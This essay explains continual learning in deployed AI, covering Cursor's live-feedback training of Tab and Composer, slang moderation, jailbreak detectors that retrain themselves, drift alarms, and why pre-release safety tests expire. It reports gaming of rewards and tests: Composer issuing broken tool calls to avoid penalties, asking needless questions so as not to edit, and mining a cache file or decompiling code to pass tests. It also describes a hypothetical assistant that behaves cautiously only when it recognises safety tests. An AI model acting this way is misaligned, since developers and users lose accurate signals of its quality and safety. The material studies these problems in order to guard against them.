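Wrong suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes the existing code doesn't show what the programmer will do next. The tool's developer can add a separate model that predicts whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, and hide suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested such filters on live users. Programmers accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but used the tool to write a smaller share of their code.

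Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

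Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change in the model's weights $\theta$ would alter its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Each accepted suggestion makes similar suggestions more likely, and each rejected one makes them less likely. The average must be over suggestions from the current policy, $\pi_\theta$. After a single update, the existing data come from the previous policy, so the estimate is no longer exact. Importance weights could correct for the difference but would add noise. Cursor instead released each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collected fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

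The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would show 79 for the same work and programmers would still accept about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to about 54.

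That looks better than the filters' result, but Jackson and colleagues do not say how they made the comparison. They also do not say how much code the accepted suggestions contained, which matters because shorter suggestions are easier to accept.

The rule also has a drawback when programming habits change. If Tab does badly with a new software library, it learns to show nothing there, so it gets no feedback from programmers. It can then discover that they have become more likely to accept its suggestions only through exploration, which becomes rarer as its policy becomes more certain.

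### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web to carry out a programmer's request. The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, describes training it in simulated coding sessions, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so Cursor added training on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

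1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

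The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor keeps the details of the reward secret, but *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that its engineers use to judge changes to the agent's surrounding software. The first is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error report probably was not.

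Live training gets less information from each request than simulation does. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, explains that a simulated task can be run 16 or 128 times. Comparing the attempts shows which were unusually good. A real request gets one attempt, so a complaint could mean that the answer was poor or that the task was hard. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise.

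Failed attempts also do more harm in live training, where a user receives the bad code, than in simulation, where they waste computing time. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds that people will not use a bad model, so it will get no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation and uses live training to refine the model.

Cursor reports the following A/B results for Composer 1.5, an earlier version:

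| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. If 10% of conversations had contained a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about three fewer such conversations per thousand. The first two measures also resemble the responses that Composer trains on, so the test may share the weakness of the ratings that misled OpenAI in April 2025. The fall in latency is harder to dismiss, but a faster agent may attract fewer complaints even if its code is no better.

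### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

The model learned to make broken calls even though Cursor had discarded those examples from training. This is probably because genuine attempts at hard tasks often received negative rewards, so training made them less probable. Probabilities must add up to 1, so everything else the model might do became more probable, including the broken calls, which training did not penalize. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these calls in the training data as negative examples.

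Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the broken calls. Heule and Katz describe alerts that could reveal such a problem because they go off when errors for a particular tool and model rise well above their normal level. A sudden jump would trigger the alerts, but a slow rise over dozens of checkpoints might not if Cursor kept recalculating that level.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor's monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses with edits, and the team changed the reward until the share stabilised.

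Tab's reward has the same feature by design, since showing nothing earns 0 and a doubtful suggestion earns less. This works for autocomplete because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer for an edit and gets a needless question still has no edit. Cursor could not just penalise questions, because a vague request may need one. Cursor's wider set of tests checks how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer.

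### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they argue, a higher reward means a better model.

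Cassano says that Composer can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks it has learned are rewarded in simulation. In live training, such tricks are rewarded only if they also work on real requests.

But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Users presumably disliked needless questions, yet the reward kept favouring such questions until Cursor's staff intervened. The problem showed up in a chart of editing rates, which a company can also draw for simulated sessions.

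Cursor has caught its model cheating in simulation. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a program and trained the model to rebuild it, using the program's tests to determine the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both tricks with AI monitoring tools before any customer was involved. Nobody has published a comparison of how many hacks arise in simulated training and in training on customer use, or how long they last.

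### Whose behaviour the model learns

Frequent updates should help a policy keep up with its users, because when programmers start using a new framework, examples of it enter the training data within hours.

Recent data can still be unrepresentative of the users, though. Between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. in Berlin, it is the middle of the night in California. A checkpoint trained on data from those hours would learn mostly from people in Europe, Africa and Asia, then serve Americans as their working day began. Similarly, weekend hobbyists would shape the model that professionals use on Monday. Cursor could correct for this by balancing its batches or mixing in data from other hours, but its account mentions neither.

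The most active users have the most influence on training if every interaction counts equally. If a tenth of users make 50 requests a day and the rest make two, the heavy users supply about 74% of the training data. They may be more experienced and want the agent to act without explanation. Training toward that preference would make the agent worse for beginners even as average satisfaction rose.

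Jackson and colleagues see this sensitivity to the user population as an advantage, because it would let Cursor tailor Composer to a particular organisation or type of work. That could help a company with unusual habits. But when all users share one model, this sensitivity makes a group's influence depend on how much it uses the product.

Williams and Carroll found that models can learn to treat a few vulnerable users differently, which suggests a subtler danger for coding agents. A coding agent can detect whether a project has automated tests. If people without tests rarely notice subtle errors, they will complain less about careless code, and training could make the agent less careful in those projects specifically. No one has reported this in Composer.

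### Harm that appears after the reward

Most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, which is soon enough for a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, since users will be judging a finished result.

An eight-hour job lasts longer than a retraining cycle. By the time the user judges the result, Cursor may have replaced the model that started the job, so the feedback would be about an old policy. Cassano accepts that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle for this reason.

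Long jobs also make it harder to tell which action caused a failure, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects a single step. It inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that step only. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) similarly treats a user's next message as the hint. The method improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks, but it learned from old WildChat logs rather than a live product.

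Neither method helps if the user never notices the mistake. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases persisted. The study found that the accumulated problems slowed later work.

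Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before Cursor described training Composer on live use, and they could use models from several companies. The study therefore does not show that live training makes code worse. It is also observational, so its results depend on how well the comparison projects match the adopters. It does show problems that appear weeks or months after a programmer accepts the code, too late to affect a reward based on the next message. Checking whether code stays in the project does not solve this, because bad code can stay if nobody looks at it again.

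Cursor could add code complexity to the reward, but the model could then game that measure. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score.

### How much testing fits into five hours

The main published check before release is CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies both a task and a known solution. The tasks are harder and vaguer than those in public tests. The Cursor Research Team reports that the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used benchmarks.

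Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months, partly because tests become outdated as the work changes. With a new checkpoint every five hours, about 430 could be tested on the same version in three months. Small declines could add up, as they could at Amazon. A loss of 0.05 percentage points per update would be too small to notice, but after 100 updates, which would take only three weeks, the loss would reach five points. Comparing each checkpoint with one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

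The tasks also come from people who build an AI coding tool, so they may never expose a regression that affects students, or programmers who write their requests in Hindi. A private test can also leak into training. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor says it accidentally trained this later model on an old copy of its own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement.

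Jain says that tests on live traffic catch regressions that CursorBench misses, such as code that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the programmer. If 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied message, Cursor would need about 140,000 conversations with each version for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one it reported. A busy product may collect that many quickly. But to detect the same change for a programming language that appears in 1% of conversations, Cursor would need about 14 million conversations in total with each version. It would also produce more than 30 newer checkpoints during a week-long test of one.

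A fast cycle allows fast repairs. If a fault appears at noon, Cursor can have a corrected model ready by evening, whereas BlenderBot's users waited months. But speed helps only with faults that somebody has noticed, and each extra hour of testing makes the data a little older. Amazon handled this conflict by limiting how far each update could move from the last. Cursor does not mention such a limit for live updates in its published account.

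Cursor's account also omits how many checkpoints have failed the tests, whether Cursor has withdrawn any after release, and how the results differed between beginners and experts or between programming languages. It describes no safety tests between checkpoints, such as checks on whether the agent has become more likely to delete files or expose passwords. The main text of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* contains no safety evaluation either, although the team watched for odd habits during simulated training and added rewards when, for example, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor may run safety tests that it does not describe, but outsiders cannot judge from its account whether five hours is long enough.

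### After Composer 2

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Its announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention live training. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and agents, but that model's announcement describes ordinary training before release. The announcement also promised more models of Composer's size.

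Cursor (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports that the model went through a wider set of safeguard tests before release than any earlier model, followed by outside testing. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes longer reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. Neither mentions live updates. Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor had become Grok Build and kept its agent software.

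Other companies have described slower methods. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, gave a small group of users early access to a model so that it could adjust the model's behaviour before full release. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* says that reinforcement learning had made the model overthink and check its own work too often, faults that a standard coding benchmark did not capture. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, measures how often users accept its models' suggestions, but *Mellum* (2025) describes training the models on examples and ranked pairs of answers, not on a continuous stream of acceptances. In March 2026, the month Cursor described its five-hour cycle, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) still treated models that stop learning at release as the norm.

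## Filters and detectors that meet new language

Companies usually put a safety classifier, like BlenderBot 3's, between a chatbot and its users to catch harmful messages and replies. The classifier offers some protection if the chatbot learned something bad in training, and a company can retrain a small classifier far more often than a large chatbot. But both learn from past language, so both can fail at the same time when users adopt new slang or find new ways to misuse the chatbot.

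### Slang that adults misread

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested whether leading language models could interpret the slang of Generation Alpha, people born between 2010 and 2024, well enough to moderate it. The study collected 100 expressions from games, social media and video sites. Four language models, 12 professional moderators, 18 parents and 24 young people aged 11 to 14 then interpreted them. The test scored whether they could identify what an expression meant, how its meaning changed with the setting, and how someone could use it to do harm.

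| Group | Meaning | Setting | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude | 68.1% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 64.2% | 52.3% | 38.4% |
| Moderators | 72.0% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini | 62.4% | 48.7% | 36.2% |
| Parents | 68.0% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 58.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% |

Claude did slightly better than the moderators at recognising harm, but both adults and models missed more than half of it. Many of the expressions look innocent. "Let him cook" can encourage a player or mock one, and a keyword list cannot distinguish the two uses. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, points to the same difficulty, since slang often reuses ordinary words and a model has to work out their meaning from the conversation. Mehta and Giunchiglia's models recognised 66% to 76% of direct risks such as open bullying, but only 38% to 49%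 of disguised ones and 32% to 42% of those caused by an expression changing its meaning.

The table probably exaggerates the gap between children and models. The researchers graded the models against interpretations that Generation Alpha participants had approved, and showed the children screenshots but gave the models only the expression. A deployed filter usually sees the surrounding message, and in the Korean test of new words, a single example sentence nearly tripled the models' scores. However, the researchers prompted the models to look for safety problems, a hint that a filter sorting ordinary chat does not get for each suspicious phrase.

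Filtering slang more strictly also risks blocking harmless messages. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that false alarms were 23% more common for variants of expressions used in minority youth communities. A filter that blocks all language it does not recognize would most affect groups whose language is rare in its training data.

### Looking up new words

The four models in that study are now several generations old. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in Chinese, using terms that look harmless but have acquired a harmful meaning. "Android", for example, has become an insult for people the speaker considers low-status. The test contained 490 sentences that used such terms harmfully and 134 in which new terms were harmless.

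Five commercial moderation services detected between 0% and 26% of the harmful sentences. GPT-4o detected 56%, and Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025, detected 92%. The service that scored 0% also flagged nothing in a second test with ordinary toxic language, so its result does not show a particular weakness with new words. Newer language models generally did better, which suggests that more recent training data helps.

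A company cannot wait for a new model each time a word changes, so Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search the web for a doubtful term before judging the sentence. It detected 93% of the harmful sentences, and its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged 2 of the 134 harmless ones. Search helped most with terms unfamiliar to the original model, raising detection from 85% to 94%. One such term came from a televised gala in February 2024, four months after the original model's training data ended, and without search that model invented a meaning for it.

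The comparison with Gemini was uneven, because only the small model could search. The choice of terms also favoured searching. Cui and colleagues counted a term as harmful only if the first page of search results showed its harmful meaning, so the test left out terms too new to appear there, such as an insult that a group of schoolchildren had coined the week before. The 134 harmless sentences were too few to measure false alarms well, since two errors among them are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%.

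### A detector that retrains itself

The ways people misuse models change, as vocabulary does. A jailbreak is a message meant to get around a model's safety training. Developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks, so users switch to others, and a detector trained on the old ones receives more and more messages unlike its training data.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance declined over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on human-labelled messages from the first month and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

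Human labels for every new message would be too expensive, so they tried self-training:

1. People label the first month's messages, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels the following week's messages.
3. The developer adds these messages to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct, and retrains it on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector labels the next week's messages, and the cycle repeats.

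Suppose people have labelled jailbreak A, jailbreak B shares most of A's wording, and jailbreak C resembles B but not A. The original detector would miss C but detect B with confidence. Once B is in the training set, the next detector can detect C. Self-training can therefore follow a gradual change, as long as the intermediate cases arrive first.

When set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake, a detector that self-trained weekly caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while an unchanged detector caught 95.8%. A detector retrained each week on human labels also caught 99.7%. In the last month of data, the unchanged detector caught 94.5%, while the self-trained one still caught 99.7%.

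### When wrong labels enter the training data

If C arrives before B, the detector may confidently label C harmless. Retraining on that label then teaches the next detector to accept messages like C, whereas better data might have corrected the mistake. Similarly, if the detector flags an innocent request, retraining can teach the next detector to flag others like it.

Piet and colleagues found signs of this when they made the starting conditions worse. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed 1% false positive rate.

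| Starting labels and updates | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly updates | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly updates | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly updates | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month, weekly updates, only an added classification layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the rows below the first, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Human labels kept performance high in every row, so the detector could learn the newer jailbreaks, and the problem was the labels it generated itself. With one week of starting labels, the self-trained detector also could not reach a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, probably because it had come to give some ordinary requests very high jailbreak scores.

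The evidence is mixed. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the detector that started from one week and retrained weekly still beat the unchanged one, by 97.3% to 95.5%. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, and the unchanged detector's score in the main experiment had a margin of two percentage points, so the variations that scored below it may have done so by chance. The gap between self-labels and human labels is harder to attribute to chance.

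They describe the method as training on the detector's high-confidence predictions, although the main experiment used its label for every message. The confident labels seem to matter, since the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when they retrained only on the half of the messages the detector was least certain about.

The problem would be harder for a public chatbot, because jailbreaks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in this dataset, where they made up about one message in six. If they made up one in 1,000, a million messages would contain 1,000 jailbreaks, of which the detector would catch 997, and 999,000 ordinary requests, of which it would wrongly flag 999. About half the messages added to the next training set as jailbreaks would then be ordinary requests. With the dataset's proportions, the same error rates would make only about one in 200 of those labels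 wrong. A developer could use a stricter threshold for adding messages to the training set than for blocking them, but the detector would then learn less from new jailbreaks.

The drift in the dataset is also partly reconstructed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 texts from a public website. Piet and colleagues sampled these texts according to how popular each was on a given day, so the same texts recur for weeks, which makes self-training easier. The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it, so it does not address the problem BlenderBot's developers faced of separating hostile users from helpful ones.

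### Watching for sudden novelty

Piet and colleagues accept that self-training will fail if a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, so they added a second monitor that classifies messages by their effect rather than their wording. When a message draws a harmful reply, the monitor tests whether the same technique also gets harmful answers to ten unrelated requests. If the harmful answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

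This monitor needs no training on jailbreaks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, fewer than the self-trained detector. It did better than the detector on two families of automatically generated jailbreaks that were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful replies, the monitor caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

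The monitor still missed many new attacks, and it cannot protect against the first use of an attack because it works only after the model has written a harmful reply. It also relies on OpenAI's moderation tool to recognise harmful replies, and that tool can become outdated too. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor mainly to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add correctly labelled examples to the detector's training set.

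### Changed inputs and changed harm

Analysts also need to know when to look. One kind of drift alarm compares recent inputs with older ones. Let $P(x)$ be the share of older messages in category $x$ and $Q(x)$ the share of recent ones. With $M = (P+Q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The score is 0 when the two sets have the same mix, and it grows as they diverge. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a chosen threshold, and it needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

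In the support chatbot example, the experts' share of customers fell from 80% to 40%, which gives a divergence of 0.086 (using natural logarithms). If requests about a dangerous subject rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of messages, the divergence is only 0.0007, less than a hundredth as large, even though the chatbot receives five times as many dangerous requests. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the second change would go off constantly because of harmless changes.

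*DriftGuard* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The overall divergence between earlier and later comments was 0.0775, below the alarm threshold. Over the same period, the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments. Separate alarms for identity attacks did go off, but such alarms help only with kinds of harm that someone has thought to track and that a classifier can still recognise.

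Harm can also rise when the inputs have not changed. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, people kept asking the same kinds of questions, but the model's replies changed. A detector that checked only users' messages would have missed this change.

Inputs often change without making a model perform worse. During a football tournament, a chatbot may receive thousands of unfamiliar questions and still answer them well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore such harmless shifts. They tested a classifier on images of handwritten digits distorted in several ways. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the classifier's errors above the tolerated level, although to a person this was arguably the mildest distortion.

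### Testing the error rate continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm uses labelled errors. The developer first estimates the normal error rate from a labelled sample and calculates an upper bound on it, $U_0$. As new labels arrive, the developer calculates a lower bound, $L_t$, on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase the developer will tolerate. If $U_0$ is 2.2% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 percentage points, the lower bound has to pass 2.7%.

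An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is valid for one look at the data. If a team repeats it after every new label, the total chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the team can look as often as it likes and the total chance stays within the chosen level.

However, the average since monitoring began can change slowly. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 100 weeks and then doubles. The average takes another 33 weeks to reach 2.5%, even if every label is correct and the sample is unlimited. Starting a new test at every time point solves this but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the guarantee is only that false alarms come at least 20 time points apart on average.

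### What it costs to notice a small rise

For a simple comparison of two periods, the number of labelled replies needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of harmful replies. The number 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

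| Rise in harmful replies | Labels per period | Harmful replies expected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.5% | about 13,800 | 276 and 345 |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | about 78,000 | 78 and 117 |

At 30 seconds per label, the first comparison takes about 115 hours of labeling for each period, and the second takes about 650. The second rise is a tenth the size of the first in absolute terms, but on a service that sends a billion replies a day, it would add 500,000 harmful replies daily. A company that wants the same sensitivity for teenagers, or for people writing in Hindi, needs this many labels from each group.

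These figures assume perfect labels. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a true rise from 0.10% to 0.15% looks like a rise from about 1.10% to 1.15%. Detecting that rise would then take about 710,000 labels per period. Assuming perfect labels is optimistic, since professional moderators recognised only 38% of the possible harms in Mehta and Giunchiglia's slang test.

A company can reduce the number of labels it needs by reviewing mainly the replies that a classifier flags as suspicious. This works for familiar kinds of harm but would miss new slang that the classifier rates as harmless, so the company also needs to review a random sample. *DriftGuard* found that retraining on high-risk and uncertain examples gave a better balance between catching toxic comments and overall accuracy than retraining on a random balanced sample. Piet and colleagues' detector got worse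 when it retrained only on uncertain messages, but it had labeled those messages itself, so uncertain messages are probably the best ones for human reviewers to label and the worst ones for self-training.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Language models can label replies much more cheaply than people. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rate from many model labels, then correct the estimate by using a few human labels to measure how far off the model's labels are. The method keeps its guarantee against false alarms however inaccurate the labelling model is.

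The test used a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method, which uses both human and model labels, raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. It needed roughly 30 fewer human labels but used about 7,500 model labels. With a stronger labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

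*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) relies on estimated errors during monitoring. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without any new human labels need assumptions about the deployed model that are difficult to check. Those assumptions may fail when the language is new, because a model may misinterpret a word with high confidence.

The labelling model can change as well. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a company that uses another provider's model as a judge. If the provider updates the model, scores may fall even though the product is no worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and having the judge rescore them regularly. A worse product cannot affect those scores, so any change in them must come from the judge. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a real change of model version, and in 110 of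 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. The common practice of repeating an ordinary test on recent scores gave false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Fixed examples can't show whether a judge handles new language correctly. If the judge stays the same but misclassifies teenagers' new slang, its scores on last year's examples will not change. The company would have to add newly labelled examples, preferably with help from people who use the slang, and measure the judge against those separately.

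### What companies have published

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, trains its chat filter on its own slang and reported that it checked 2.5 billion messages a day (Roblox, 2024). At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block up to 2.5 million innocent messages daily. The company says thousands of human experts oversee its moderation systems and keep training them on new problems (Roblox, 2025).

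Roblox (2026) reports that its staff can respond to a real-world event within minutes by changing fixed rules, while its small specialised models learn new language from a continuously updated mixture of real and simulated messages. Roblox acknowledges that these models are poor at finding terms whose meaning is still changing, so it now sends messages they classify with low confidence to much larger models. The larger models are too slow to check every message and can add false alarms.

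A small model that forwards only low-confidence cases to a larger model won't forward new slang that it misclassifies with high confidence. It might, for example, classify "let him cook" as a remark about food. Sending a random sample of high-confidence cases to the larger model, or to a person, would reveal some of these errors.

OpenAI monitors replies as well as messages. According to The Decoder, before releasing a model, the company has it write new replies in recent real conversations. It counts the failures and uses them to predict how common they will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI measures the same failures in production traffic and compares them with the prediction. A mismatch can mean that the prediction was wrong or that users have started doing something new.

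Outside researchers can rarely make this comparison because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually cannot share private conversations. These researchers depend on public collections such as WildChat, which also supplied the ordinary requests for Piet and colleagues' dataset. OpenAI warns that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that the way people use AI has changed since the chats were collected. To find out how much this matters, OpenAI had five recent models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the results against recent production data.

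## Safety tests and legal approval for models that keep changing

Most safety tests take place only before release, though OpenAI measures some of a model's failures again once the public is using it. Many of the rules that rely on pre-release tests assume that customers will use the same system the testers examined, which is not the case when the system keeps learning.

### How a safety test expires

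The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to illustrate the problem. Testers ask CodeBot for malware and report that it refuses. Their report stays valid until the next version if the developer then freezes the weights, but if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, it soon describes a model that is no longer in use.

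Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write a system's output probabilities as $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. Here $x$ is the request and $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system has retained by turn $t$ of session $s$, including its weights and any stored memories. A frozen system stays in its initial state, $z_{0,0}$. If testers send 3,000 dangerous requests and get no harmful replies, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1%, but only for the state they tested. A learning system's state changes after testing, and if each user has a separate memory, each user interacts with a different state.

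CodeBot could stop refusing harmful requests even if no one attacks it. Some users respond to a refusal by saying that they are security professionals with permission to test a system. Many of them are telling the truth and are pleased when CodeBot complies, so if it learns from user satisfaction, it will learn to comply more often. Suppose that 95 of every 100 users who push back are honest and five are criminals. All 100 may rate the code highly, and the criminals' victims are not there to rate it, so the five mistakes will not appear in the ratings.

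The essay describes two other ways the test could stop being valid. CodeBot might pick up hacking techniques from legitimate security researchers, or it might learn to recognise the formal phrasing of safety tests and behave more cautiously in response. Testing more often could make the second problem worse. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model may overfit to tests that developers repeat, especially if the results feed into its training.

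These scenarios are hypothetical, but there is related evidence. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, a model with safety training learned to encourage drug use when simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

### Limits, logs and separate parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and require a new test when it exceeds that limit. This would prevent the gradual build-up of changes that Amazon's weekly limits allowed, because each updated model would be compared with the tested version.

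The limit gives less protection if it applies to the average over all messages than if it applies to dangerous requests alone. If the model's reply probabilities on dangerous requests may change by at most one percentage point, a failure rate that was below 0.1% stays below 1.1%. But if the limit applies to the average and dangerous requests make up one message in 1,000, the model could stop refusing them altogether and the average would move by only 0.1 percentage points.

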